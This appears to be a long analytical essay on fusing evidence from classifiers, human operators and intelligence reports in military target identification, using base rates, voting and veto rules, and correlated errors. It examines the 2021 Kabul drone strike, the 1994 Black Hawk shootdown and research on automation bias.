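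When channels report probabilities instead of yes or no, the system has to count the base rate only once. *Multistatic-Radar RCS-Signature Recognition of Aerial Vehicles* (2024) compares several ways of combining the probabilities that different radars assign to types of drone, including averaging, taking the highest value and a Bayesian formula. Each radar's probability already includes the base rate, so the Bayesian formula divides out the extra copies. Without that step, multiplying the odds from the three channels above would count the rarity of launchers three times and give a belief of 19% instead of 98.8%.

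The 98.8% still leaves open whose launcher it is.

### When launchers are rarer

The base rate is the proportion of launchers among vehicles like this one before any channel gives its answer. If it falls, the same three answers support a much weaker belief:

| Launchers among such vehicles | After the classifier's yes | After the operator's yes as well | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 48.6% | 89.5% | 98.8% |
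| 1 in 200 | 8.3% | 44.9% | 89.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 14.0% | 61.9% |

The earlier calculation gave a threshold of 80%, where the harm of hitting a lorry was four times the value of hitting a launcher. The channels are the same in every row, but how many must agree to pass that threshold depends on how common launchers are. With one launcher in 20 vehicles, the classifier and the operator are enough. With one in 200, all three channels have to agree, and with one in 1,000 even that falls short.

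A base rate depends on which vehicles count as similar. Few ordinary lorries use a forest track close to the front, but hundreds may use the main road ten kilometres behind it. Applying the track's base rate to the road would make each positive report there look far more reliable than it is. Doctors face the same choice when they ask how common a disease is among similar patients.

Two people can disagree about the base rate and still agree on the strength of the evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks that one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, and a commander thinks that one in 20 is. Both can accept that three yeses multiply the odds by 1,620. Their disagreement is then about how common launchers are in the district, which more reconnaissance might settle.

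The error rates are uncertain too. Suppose the classifier's false alarm rate among half-hidden lorries could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Its likelihood ratio then lies between 4.5 and 18. With one launcher in 20 vehicles, the final belief lies between 95.5% and 98.8%, so the uncertainty hardly matters. With one in 200, the range is 67% to 89%. A commander who sees only the higher figure would be overconfident, so it would be better to report the range than a single number.

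### Which answers should permit an attack

A force may prefer a simple rule to a calculation, such as "attack only if all three channels give a yes". The results of three such rules for 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them launchers, are easy to compare:

| Rule | Launchers attacked | Other vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that hit a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three give a yes | 28 | 0.3 | 99% |
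| At least two give a yes | 47 | 14 | 77% |
| At least one gives a yes | 50 | 195 | 20% |

Requiring unanimity lets 22 launchers escape, mostly because the intelligence source misses so many. With majority voting, the force hits most of those launchers, but it also hits about 14 more vehicles that are not launchers. If hitting one of those vehicles does as much harm as hitting a launcher does good, majority voting is better than unanimity. If it does four times as much harm, the 14 mistakes outweigh all 47 successes, and it would be better not to attack at all.

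Majority voting is well regarded because of its use in fault-tolerant computing. Designers of a control system may run three computers in parallel and use whatever output at least two of them produce, so that one faulty machine can't bring the system down. The three computers receive the same inputs and should produce the same output, so a disagreement means something has broken. The system also has to keep producing output during a disagreement, because an aircraft in flight, for example, needs continuous control.

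Neither condition usually holds for an attack. The three channels have different information and can disagree while all of them work properly. Holding fire is nearly always possible, although it can be dangerous when the launcher is about to fire. The two errors also differ in kind, because a launcher that escapes may be found again or may kill people later, whereas attacking a lorry by mistake kills its driver. A rule that treats the errors as equal therefore depends on a judgement about how to weigh them.

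Majority voting also ignores which channels make up the majority. If the classifier and operator give a yes and intelligence gives a no, the vehicle is 73% likely to be a launcher. If the operator and intelligence give a yes and the classifier gives a no, the figure is only 33%. The rule permits both attacks, even though the vehicle in the second case is twice as likely to be something else as it is to be a launcher. A calculation that uses each channel's error rates would distinguish the two cases.

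Some military systems calculate in this way. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes a Bayesian process that combines radar, data links and other sources to identify targets at sea, in the air and on land. Such systems can use tables of losses, which assign a penalty to each wrong identification, and switch tables when the alert state changes from peace to tension. A reviewer can at least find the value judgments in these tables. However, a simple rule is easier to teach and audit, and if the error rates are guesses, the calculation may be no more accurate than the rule.

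### A "no", an abstention and silence

A "no" from a channel is evidence against a launcher, but it is weaker if the channel often misses launchers. Its strength is the chance of a no when the vehicle is a launcher, divided by the chance of a no when it is another vehicle. For the classifier, this ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.95, so a no cuts the odds of a launcher by a factor of 9.5. A no from the operator cuts them by a factor of 9, and a no from intelligence by a factor of only about 3, because intelligence misses 30% of launchers.

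An abstention means that the channel examined the vehicle and could not tell what it was. An operator looking at a delayed, blocky picture should be able to abstain, because a system that accepts only yes or no forces a guess. If operators abstain equally often for launchers and lorries, an abstention does not change the odds. After a yes from the classifier and the operator, an abstention by the intelligence analyst leaves the belief at 89.5%, while a no would lower it to 73%.

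If crews hide launchers under trees more often than drivers park lorries there, an abstention caused by an unclear picture would make a launcher slightly more likely. But that inference would also count against a farmer who parked in the shade, and a force would need very good data on local parking habits before relying on it. It is safer to treat an abstention as no evidence.

The meaning of silence depends on why no answer arrived. If an analyst searched fresh pictures of the wood and would have reported any launcher, silence is close to a no. If the analyst never received the pictures, silence isn't evidence either way about the vehicle.

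DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* describes a system for identifying friendly forces. An operator points it at a possible target and sends an electronic query. A reply identifies the target as friendly. Without a reply, the target is "unknown", not hostile. A friendly vehicle with a broken transmitter would not reply, and neither would a civilian lorry that never carried one.

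Labels with more than two values help preserve these differences. One scheme for the US Navy's Aegis ships has five values, from "hostile" to "friend", with three grades of unknown between them. In general, only "hostile" leads directly to an engagement. A yes-or-no system has to classify each grade of unknown as either hostile or not hostile, and someone may die as a result.

### A veto for protected objects

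So far, a "no" from a channel has meant only that the vehicle is not a launcher, but a channel may also identify the vehicle as an ambulance. Under majority voting, two channels that indicate a launcher would still outvote that channel. Under a veto rule, any channel that reports a protected object, such as an ambulance or a hospital, stops the attack whatever the others report.

The strongest reason for a veto is that the other channels may have no information about the feature that matters. An operator may see a red cross on the side of a vehicle, while the classifier has learned only outlines and heat. The classifier's positive result then reflects the vehicle's shape and is no evidence that the red cross is absent, so counting it as a vote against the operator's report would be a mistake.

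Another example with invented numbers shows how far one report can shift the belief. Suppose that, of 1,000 vehicles, 50 are launchers, 10 are ambulances and the rest are lorries. The classifier and intelligence have the same error rates as before, and ambulances trigger false alarms as often as lorries do. An operator reports a red cross on 90% of ambulances and, by mistake, on one in 1,000 of the other vehicles. If the classifier and intelligence indicate a launcher but the operator reports a red cross, majority voting would permit the attack, even though the vehicle is about 48% likely to be a launcher and equally likely to be an ambulance.

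Armies already accept this reasoning for their own troops. DVIDS describes "don't shoot me" systems, which broadcast the position that someone is about to attack. Any friendly unit at that position sends back a warning. The attacker should not ignore that warning just because a camera and an intelligence report both suggested an enemy. Civilians have no such transmitter, so the only warning of their presence may be a sighting by one channel.

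The case against a veto is that false reports accumulate as channels are added. If each of three channels wrongly reports a protected object for 5% of launchers, and the errors are independent, the veto blocks attacks on about 14% of launchers. An enemy who learns of the rule may also unlawfully paint red crosses on launchers. Supporters of majority voting can fairly argue that one faulty channel should not be able to shield a launcher that is firing on a town.

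A veto that pauses the attack answers much of this objection. Before the attack can resume, someone has to check the report of a red cross, perhaps from another angle. Evidence from other channels can lift the veto only if it concerns the red cross, so another match with a launcher's outline would not count. If no one can make that check, holding fire is the better default, and the legal presumption of civilian status supports this. Some launchers will escape, but the alternative is to attack vehicles that a working channel has just identified as ambulances.

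### Ignorance and conflict

A belief of 50% can arise because no channel had a good look at the vehicle or because two good channels contradict each other. A commander might send another drone if the views were poor, or look for a fault if the channels contradict each other.

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer developed in 1976 from Arthur Dempster's work, distinguishes conflict between channels from a lack of information. It can assign a channel's belief to sets of possibilities as well as single ones. If a channel has no information, all its belief goes to "launcher or lorry". Conflict is the amount of belief that two channels place on incompatible possibilities, found by multiplying their shares for each incompatible pair and adding the results. If the classifier puts 0.9 on "launcher", the operator puts 0.9 on "lorry" and both leave 0.1 on "launcher or lorry", the conflict is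 0.81. If neither channel has any information, the conflict is zero. Dempster's rule for combining channels discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest until it adds up to 1. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected to this scaling with an example that *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, by Dezert, Tchamova and Han, sets out in numbers. One doctor puts 0.9 on meningitis and 0.1 on a brain tumour. Another puts 0.9 on concussion and 0.1 on a brain tumour. The rule discards the 99% that conflicts and assigns a belief of 1 to a tumour, which both doctors thought unlikely.

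Part of the problem is that each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero. Bayes' rule would produce the same certainty from these inputs if all three diseases had started out equally likely. A channel should almost never rule out a real possibility. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, defends the rule by deriving it from two assumptions that he considers arguably reasonable, but he accepts that it can be hard to judge whether pieces of evidence are independent. So the theory has the same difficulty with dependent channels as Bayes' rule.

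Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with an electric circuit in which currents through three lamps represented the doctors' beliefs. With both sources switched on, meningitis and concussion each received about 45% of the current and the tumour 10%. This is weak evidence against the rule, because currents in such a circuit add up, so the result was bound to resemble an average, and the behaviour of a circuit doesn't show how a person should combine two medical opinions.

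*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes Yager's rule, which moves conflicting belief to "don't know" instead of discarding it. The paper favors assigning the conflict to narrower sets of possibilities, which gives a more definite answer. Before an attack, however, "don't know" may be more useful because it keeps the conflict visible and gives the commander a reason to look again.

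*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) goes further and argues that some evidence should not be combined at all. Two sources can be combined only if a single set of facts could fit both. When the classifier strongly indicates a launcher and the operator clearly sees a lorry, the two reports may concern different vehicles, perhaps because the track switched to another vehicle under the trees. No combination rule can correct that, so the operator should first check that both reports concern the vehicle beside the wood.

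## Why channels that agree may share the same error

After three channels gave a yes, the vehicle beside the wood was 98.8% likely to be a launcher. That figure assumed that the channels' errors were unrelated, and using three channels doesn't guarantee that. If two analysts study the same blurred photograph, the blur can mislead both, so the second answer may add very little to the first.

A common cause is a single fault, assumption or source that makes several channels make the same error. Channels that share one can agree even when they are wrong, so a commander who relies on the number of channels that agree will be too confident.

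### The calculation when errors overlap

In the earlier example, the operator confirmed only 10% of the classifier's false alarms. Suppose instead that pipes under a tarpaulin tend to fool both the operator and the classifier, and that the operator confirms 60% of the classifier's false alarms and 95% of its correct calls.

After a yes from the classifier, the likelihood ratio of the operator's yes is now 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.6, instead of 9. The classifier had already brought the odds to 18 to 19, so the operator brings them to

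(18 / 19) × (0.95 / 0.60) = 1.5

which is a belief of 60%. An intelligence report whose errors are unrelated to the other two still multiplies the odds by 10, which makes them 15 to 1.

| Channels that give a yes | Belief if errors are unrelated | Belief if the operator shares the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Classifier and operator | 89.5% | 60% |
| Classifier, operator and intelligence | 98.8% | 94% |

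The classifier and the operator together pass the 80% threshold if their errors are unrelated, but fall well short of it if they share errors. The intelligence report adds far more than the operator does, even though its source misses 30% of launchers, because that source makes its mistakes about different vehicles. If only one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, and all three sources identify a vehicle as one, the probability that they are right is 59%, compared with 89% if all their errors were unrelated.

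Testing each channel separately would not reveal the problem. Among 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them launchers, the classifier flags 45 launchers and about 47 other vehicles. The operator confirms about 43 of those launchers and 28 of those other vehicles. If the operator also recognises two of the five launchers the classifier missed, and mistakes about 67 of the roughly 900 unflagged non-launchers for launchers, the operator's overall hit rate is still 90% and the false alarm rate 10%, as in the original example.

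The operator can also share the classifier's errors without copying it. Suppose that one ordinary vehicle in ten is hard to recognise, perhaps because trees half hide it. The classifier raises a false alarm for 41% of the hard vehicles and 1% of the easy ones, and the operator for 73% and 3%. These rates average out to the earlier 5% and 10%. The two err independently within each group. But most of the classifier's false alarms are for hard vehicles, which the operator usually misidentifies too, so the operator confirms 60% of the classifier's false alarms.

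A commander who knows that the vehicle is half hidden should use the rates for half-hidden vehicles. Multiplying the ratios is then valid again, but they are much lower. If the hit rates are still 90%, the two yeses together multiply the odds by only 2.7, which raises the commander's belief from 5% to about 12%.

Overlapping errors weaken a popular argument for human control. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the human who authorises each engagement as a natural fail-safe, because that person can halt an attack when the machine goes wrong. An operator whose errors were unrelated to the classifier's would stop about 43 of its 47 or so false alarms, but an operator whose errors overlap with the classifier's stops only 19. The second operator's yes is therefore much weaker evidence that the target is a launcher. The check is still useful, and a no remains strong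 evidence, since it cuts the odds of a launcher by a factor of 8.

### Where shared errors come from

The most likely cause of a shared error between the classifier and the operator is the camera they usually share. If the tarpaulin hides the load from the camera, neither can detect it. The operator can still use the surroundings as evidence, so the likelihood ratio doesn't fall all the way to 1. A box that the software draws around the vehicle can lower the ratio further through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion.

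Channels that use different cameras can still share an error if they share training data. Suppose someone mislabelled pipe lorries as launchers in an image archive, and engineers used that archive to train both the aircraft's classifier and the software that screens satellite pictures for the intelligence service. The satellite report will then repeat the aircraft's mistake. If instructors also took the pictures for the operators' recognition course from that archive, the operators will have learned the same mistake.

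Errors are even more closely linked between aircraft that run identical software, since they share its faults, as Devitt noted. If three drones all label the vehicle a launcher after viewing it from different sides, their agreement provides more evidence than one drone's label would, but it would not reveal a fault in the classifier they share.

Maps and clocks are easier to overlook because they carry no information about what a vehicle is, but analysts and mission planners rely on them to tell whether two channels are describing the same one. If both groups use a map that places the wood 300 metres too far east, they will match a report of a launcher at one farm to a lorry at the next. A clock error can pair a ten o'clock report with pictures taken at eleven, by which time the launcher may have left. Satellite navigation often supplies both position and time, so a single faulty receiver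 or enemy interference with the signal can cause both errors.

Intelligence reports can also mislead through circular reporting, in which one original claim returns by several routes and looks like confirmation. Suppose an informant tells two agencies about a launcher beside the wood. Each agency writes a report, and an analyst at a third agency reads both and writes another. If the informant's claim has a likelihood ratio of 10, it raises the probability that the launcher is there from 5% to 34%. An analyst who treats the three reports as independent will multiply the odds by 1,000 and arrive at 98%.

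The original claim might even come from the aircraft. Its classifier labels the vehicle a launcher at dawn, the label enters a database, and by noon it has become an intelligence report about a launcher beside the wood. When the operator checks the classifier's output against this report, the two are bound to agree. This loop is hard to spot because agencies hide the identity of their sources, so two reports that each cite "a reliable source" may come from two people or one.

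The remaining common cause is how people interpret what they observe. Once a team believes that a vehicle is a launcher, it may interpret every new observation to fit that belief, taking men standing around for a crew and a delivery for a resupply. Even if the observations come from excellent, separate sensors, the interpretations all depend on one hypothesis.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

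Channels built by different teams aren't necessarily independent, though people often assume they are. Software engineers tested a version of this assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. The idea came from hardware, where copies of a part can wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the independence of physical wear doesn't automatically carry over to design faults. Even in hardware, copies can fail together. An aircraft once crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system that its designers had triplicated for safety.

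That crash is an example from the best-known test of the assumption, Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. The students knew they must not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment.

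Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested "gold" version. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. On two test cases, eight programs failed at once. The statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level by a huge margin.

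Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so similar training at one university doesn't explain the result. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. One of these shared faults occurred in checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Programmers could do this from the angle at one point, which is 0 or 180 degrees when the points line up, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

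Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, as with the half-hidden vehicles. When they asked the students which parts had given them most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Compilers and testing may also catch random slips but miss shared misconceptions. If so, as ordinary testing improves each channel, the channels would have a growing proportion of their remaining errors in common.

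Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had already stated its limits. They tested versions of one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and the result means only that extra versions may add less reliability than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. The experiment is also an imperfect match for targeting, because all 27 programs received the same data and followed the same specification, while a camera and an informant have much less in common. It is good evidence against treating separate development as proof of independence, but it can't show how much the errors of any particular pair of channels overlap.

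According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cost was always a major obstacle to the method, but now that language models write programs cheaply, people have started generating many versions from one specification. Versions from one model all draw on what that model learned, whereas 27 different people wrote the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, but those companies train on much of the same public text and code. Two AI models may also share errors when one checks the other's identification of a target. Their agreement could be strong evidence or almost none, and we can't tell which until someone has counted how often both are wrong about the same vehicles.

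### Kabul, 29 August 2021

During the evacuation from Kabul airport in August 2021, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours and destroyed it with a missile. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi.

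The checking before the strike appeared thorough. U.S. Central Command (2021), whose forces carried it out, reported more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the preceding 36 hours, most from intercepted signals and some from human sources. As many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that the command associated with ISIS-K. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said the strike cell, the team running the attack, had not rushed and had cross-checked what it saw against all available intelligence.

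The intelligence had repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla as key to the next attack. At 8:52 that morning a white Corolla arrived at the compound, where a man handed its occupants a bag. The bag looked significant because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the airport attackers had used a computer bag. Later in the morning the men unloaded bags and jugs at another building, at about the time new intelligence indicated that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon they loaded the boot with what the strike cell took to be explosives. The New York Times later found that Ahmadi had been loading canisters of water to take home to his family.

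The strike cell picked this car because it had turned up at the compound and matched the warning about a white Corolla. Those two facts could be counted only once, as grounds for the initial suspicion. Later observations needed to be evidence in their own right, and most of them were of men carrying things in and out of buildings. Extra drones helped keep the right car in view, and nobody seems to have confused it with another, but the drones could not show what was in a jug.

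Some invented numbers show how eight hours of such observations can mislead. Suppose a bomber is 1.2 times as likely as an aid worker to make a given stop or carry a given bag. Eight observations of this kind multiply the odds that the person is a bomber by about 4. If the team already suspects a bomber and therefore treats each observation as three times as likely for a bomber, the same eight multiply the odds by more than 6,500. Watching for longer then raises the team's confidence far more than the evidence justifies.

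The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) reached a similar diagnosis, blaming execution errors together with "confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, thought that the intelligence had probably been sound. He thought the error was in connecting it to "that house and that car", which in Sari's terms was a failure of individuation.

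Even the use of the house is disputed. McKenzie maintained in September that ISIS-K had definitely used the compound, and pointed out that someone had launched rockets at the airport from there within a day of the strike. The New York Times identified the building Ahmadi visited as the home of his boss, whose laptop he was picking up.

Contrary evidence could not easily reach the strike cell, because the support teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but CBS News reported that no one noticed the child at the time.

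Said found no violation of the law of war, and cautioned that his investigators had time that the strike cell did not. The Intercept (2021) was more critical, describing the evidence behind such strikes as "often razor thin". These judgments are closer than they sound, because the strike cell had a great deal of evidence that someone was about to attack the airport, but very little that it was Ahmadi. It is hard for an outsider to establish how many of the 60 reports had separate origins, because Said's full report is classified, and so is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). Central Command has released 66 partly redacted pages of its own investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

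### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 14 April 1994

The Kabul strike cell interpreted many observations in the same way. An earlier American disaster involved more varied checks, including electronic queries, radar controllers and two pilots' eyesight. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks and directs other aircraft, was controlling both flights.

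The lead F-15 pilot picked up a low, slow contact on his radar. He queried it with his identification friend or foe equipment, to which coalition aircraft should reply automatically. One mode showed no valid reply, and another showed the friendly symbol for about a second and then nothing for four or five. He reported the contact to the AWACS twice, and the controllers did not mention friendly helicopters either time. He flew past once, compared what he had seen with silhouettes in a book and decided that the aircraft were Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq also flew. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", and each of them shot down one helicopter.

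Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct what lay behind each of these checks. (Leveson is the co-author of the software experiment.) Together with GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, their account gives this picture:

| Check | What it suggested to the pilots | What lay behind it |
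|---|---|---|
| Briefings | No friendly helicopters in the zone | Fighters normally entered first; the Black Hawks had an exemption that nobody had told the pilots about |
| Electronic query | Not friendly | The helicopters still had the code for flights in Turkey; the second mode's failure remains unexplained |
| AWACS | Nothing friendly at that spot | The crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area, but did not tell the pilots |
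| Visual pass | Iraqi Hinds | One fast pass each; training photos showed Black Hawks from the ground, without the extra fuel tanks these carried |
| Wingman's reply | Hinds confirmed | The wingman had seen two helicopters and had not identified them |

Each of these five channels affected how the pilots understood the next, so they were not independent. A missing electronic reply means "unknown", but to a pilot who had heard repeatedly that no friendly helicopters were about, it would have looked much more like "enemy". The same expectation made it natural to see a dark shape with tanks on its sides as a Hind. By the time the wingman spoke, the lead pilot was ready to take "I see them too" for "I agree". The wingman then fired although he had never identified his target, so only one of the two pilots who seemed to agree had made an identification.

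Several of the failures also shared an organisational cause. The Air Force's accident board listed a failure to integrate Army helicopters with Air Force operations, which helps explain why the fighter pilots didn't know the helicopters' schedule and had little practice at recognising them. The two services' radios were also largely incompatible, so the helicopters' crews could not easily have told the fighter pilots who they were.

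But not everything can be traced to one cause. The president of the accident board blamed the missing electronic replies on the helicopters' wrong code, but GAO found that he was mistaken. According to an Air Force analysis cited by Leveson and colleagues, the second mode should have produced a reply whatever code the helicopters were using. Nobody knows why it didn't, and some of this may have been bad luck. The Virginian-Pilot reported that the AWACS had found at least two identification channels working on the helicopters earlier that morning.

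The pilots also had evidence that the helicopters were friendly, because the equipment had shown a friendly aircraft for about one second. Under a veto rule like the one for protected objects, that reading would have paused the attack until someone explained it. A separate check was also available through the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS who had the authority to stop the encounter. Standing orders required the pilots to report unidentified aircraft to that officer, but the pilots did not do so. Officials in the operation told GAO they saw no reason for the hurry. Afterwards, the Pentagon and the Air Force made hundreds of changes, including adding Black Hawk flight times to the daily list of missions, which gave pilots a source of information about friendly helicopters that did not depend on radio, radar or eyesight.

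### How to test for independence

The basic test for an intelligence report is to trace it back to whoever first observed the vehicle, and to establish when and how they did so. Reports with the same origin count once, however many agencies have repeated them. An agency that must protect an informant could give each source a code, so that analysts can see when two reports share a source without learning who it is. If nobody can establish where a report came from, it is safer to treat it as a repeat. This will sometimes discount a genuine second witness, but a report that may only repeat the first is a weak basis for an attack.

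Testers can measure the joint errors of a classifier and an operator directly by showing both the same vehicles, whose identity the testers already know, and counting how often the two are wrong together. Separate test records don't show how much the errors overlap. At the error rates in the example, they could in principle overlap so heavily that agreement between the two supports a belief of only 46%, slightly less than the classifier's yes supports alone. The classifier and operator could also never make the same false alarm, in which case their agreement would be conclusive.

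A joint test of two channels needn't be very large. The classifier and the operator should both mistake about 5 in every 1,000 lorries for launchers if their errors are unrelated, but about 30 with the overlap in the example. The test has to include plenty of half-hidden lorries, and testers should report those results separately. They also have to know from a source other than the two channels what each vehicle really is. Knight and Leveson criticised two earlier experiments in which researchers had assumed that an output was correct whenever the versions agreed, because that method counts every shared mistake as a success.

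Three channels are much harder to test. To be 95% confident that triple errors are no more common than the earlier figure of one in 2,900, testers would need to check about 8,600 lorries without finding any, in conditions like those of the mission. For the far smaller failure rates that life-critical software requires, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. A claim that three channels are almost never wrong together therefore usually rests on reasoning about how they work.

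Sensors that work on different physical principles may fail under different conditions. Darkness affects an ordinary camera but not radar, so the two are unlikely to fail together at night. But a second sensor helps distinguish launchers from lorries only if they differ in what it measures. Radar may penetrate a lorry's tarpaulin, but a bundle of steel pipes underneath may still look much like a launcher's steel tubes. A receiver can pick up military radio traffic from the vehicle, which a load of pipes doesn't produce. Designers also need to check what else the sensors depend on, since a camera and a radar may still share a map, a clock or a target profile. Knight and Leveson recommended a similar practice from hardware engineering, in which designers deliberately search for common failures and change the design to remove them.

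More sensor data won't correct a team that has already made up its mind. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended placing someone in the strike cell to question its conclusions. Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* quotes him saying that this person would point out that the activity on screen "could also be very benign". This will work badly if the sceptic has attended the same briefings as everyone else. Someone who had never heard about the white Corolla would be better placed to ask how many other cars had carried jugs across Kabul that day.

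## What a remote operator's confirmation adds

When a remote operator confirms the classifier's label, the commander sees the same "yes" on the record whether the operator studied the vehicle and found separate reasons to think it is a launcher, or glanced at a box marked "launcher" and agreed. An operator who approves every label adds no evidence. Even a careful operator adds less if both operator and classifier mistake the same half-hidden lorries for launchers.

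### When a "yes" is evidence

The operator needs information that the classifier didn't use. For the vehicle beside the wood, this could be a view of the farmyard next to it, ten minutes of earlier video, or a call to the unit that deals with local civilians. If the screen shows only a cropped picture of the vehicle, the operator can only add a second reading of the same pixels.

The operator also needs time to use that information. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. Twenty people in one US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. An operator who reviews 40 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each; with 400, the operator has 72 seconds. Software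 that finds targets faster therefore weakens each confirmation unless the force also adds reviewers.

More time to review a target doesn't help if the important judgement came earlier. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected combatants in Gaza, described operators who had only seconds to review each name. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, commanders had decided how many mistakes to tolerate before operators reviewed the names.

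A display can hide uncertainty that the operator needs to see. A box marked "launcher" looks the same whether the classifier's score is 55% or 99%. A display with "launcher 55%, pipe lorry 40%" would direct the operator's attention to the load, and a warning that the classifier performs badly on vehicles under trees would be even more useful.

An operator who has the authority to refuse a strike must be able to use it in practice. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation to a superior who has been hunting the target all morning, a tired operator will tend to approve.

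Finally, the operator should have a record of refusing when refusal was right. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this, because if 95 of every 100 labels are correct, an operator who approves all of them is right 95% of the time. Supervisors need to know how often the operator confirmed incorrect labels.

### Confirming an identification and authorising an attack

An operator who confirms an identification answers a question of fact, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. The decision to authorise an attack also depends on who is nearby, how much the launcher matters and whether the attack can wait. An operator who is certain that the vehicle is a launcher can still refuse to attack because children are playing beside it.

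A commander can also authorise an attack without having seen the vehicle, relying on the operator. That is often reasonable, but the commander's approval then adds no evidence about what the vehicle is. If a log lists the classifier, the operator and the commander as three sources in agreement, at least one of them is not an independent source.

A single "approve" button merges confirming the target's identity with judging the risk to bystanders. If the operator presses "reject", a colleague on the next shift can't tell whether it was because the vehicle looked like a lorry or because a child was standing too close. An operator who presses "approve" may have thought hard about the risk to bystanders but left the identification to the software. Asking two separate questions would add a few seconds and make the record far more useful. The record should also show when the operator answered,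 since a confirmation can go out of date, especially if the link fails soon afterwards.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the aid gave no alert. For example, an operator may overlook a child near the launcher because the software drew no box around the child. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. For example, an operator may confirm a lorry carrying pipes as a launcher because the software labelled it one, even though the pipes are clearly visible.

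Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. They told 80 students that their gauges were always right. They also gave half of the students a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and warned them that it was highly reliable but not infallible. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

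Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, though on average they guessed that only about 82% of the aid's instructions were right. The true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that a warning about reliability doesn't help much if the operator thinks the software is responsible for checking.

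The students also had to use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target throughout. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people monitor automation badly when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts have the same problem, and practice alone doesn't fix it. In one flight simulation described in Aviation Today, nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone would not have been enough.

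Effects were smaller in a military identification task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. In most rounds, respondents then saw the view of an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time. Among those who got AI advice, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

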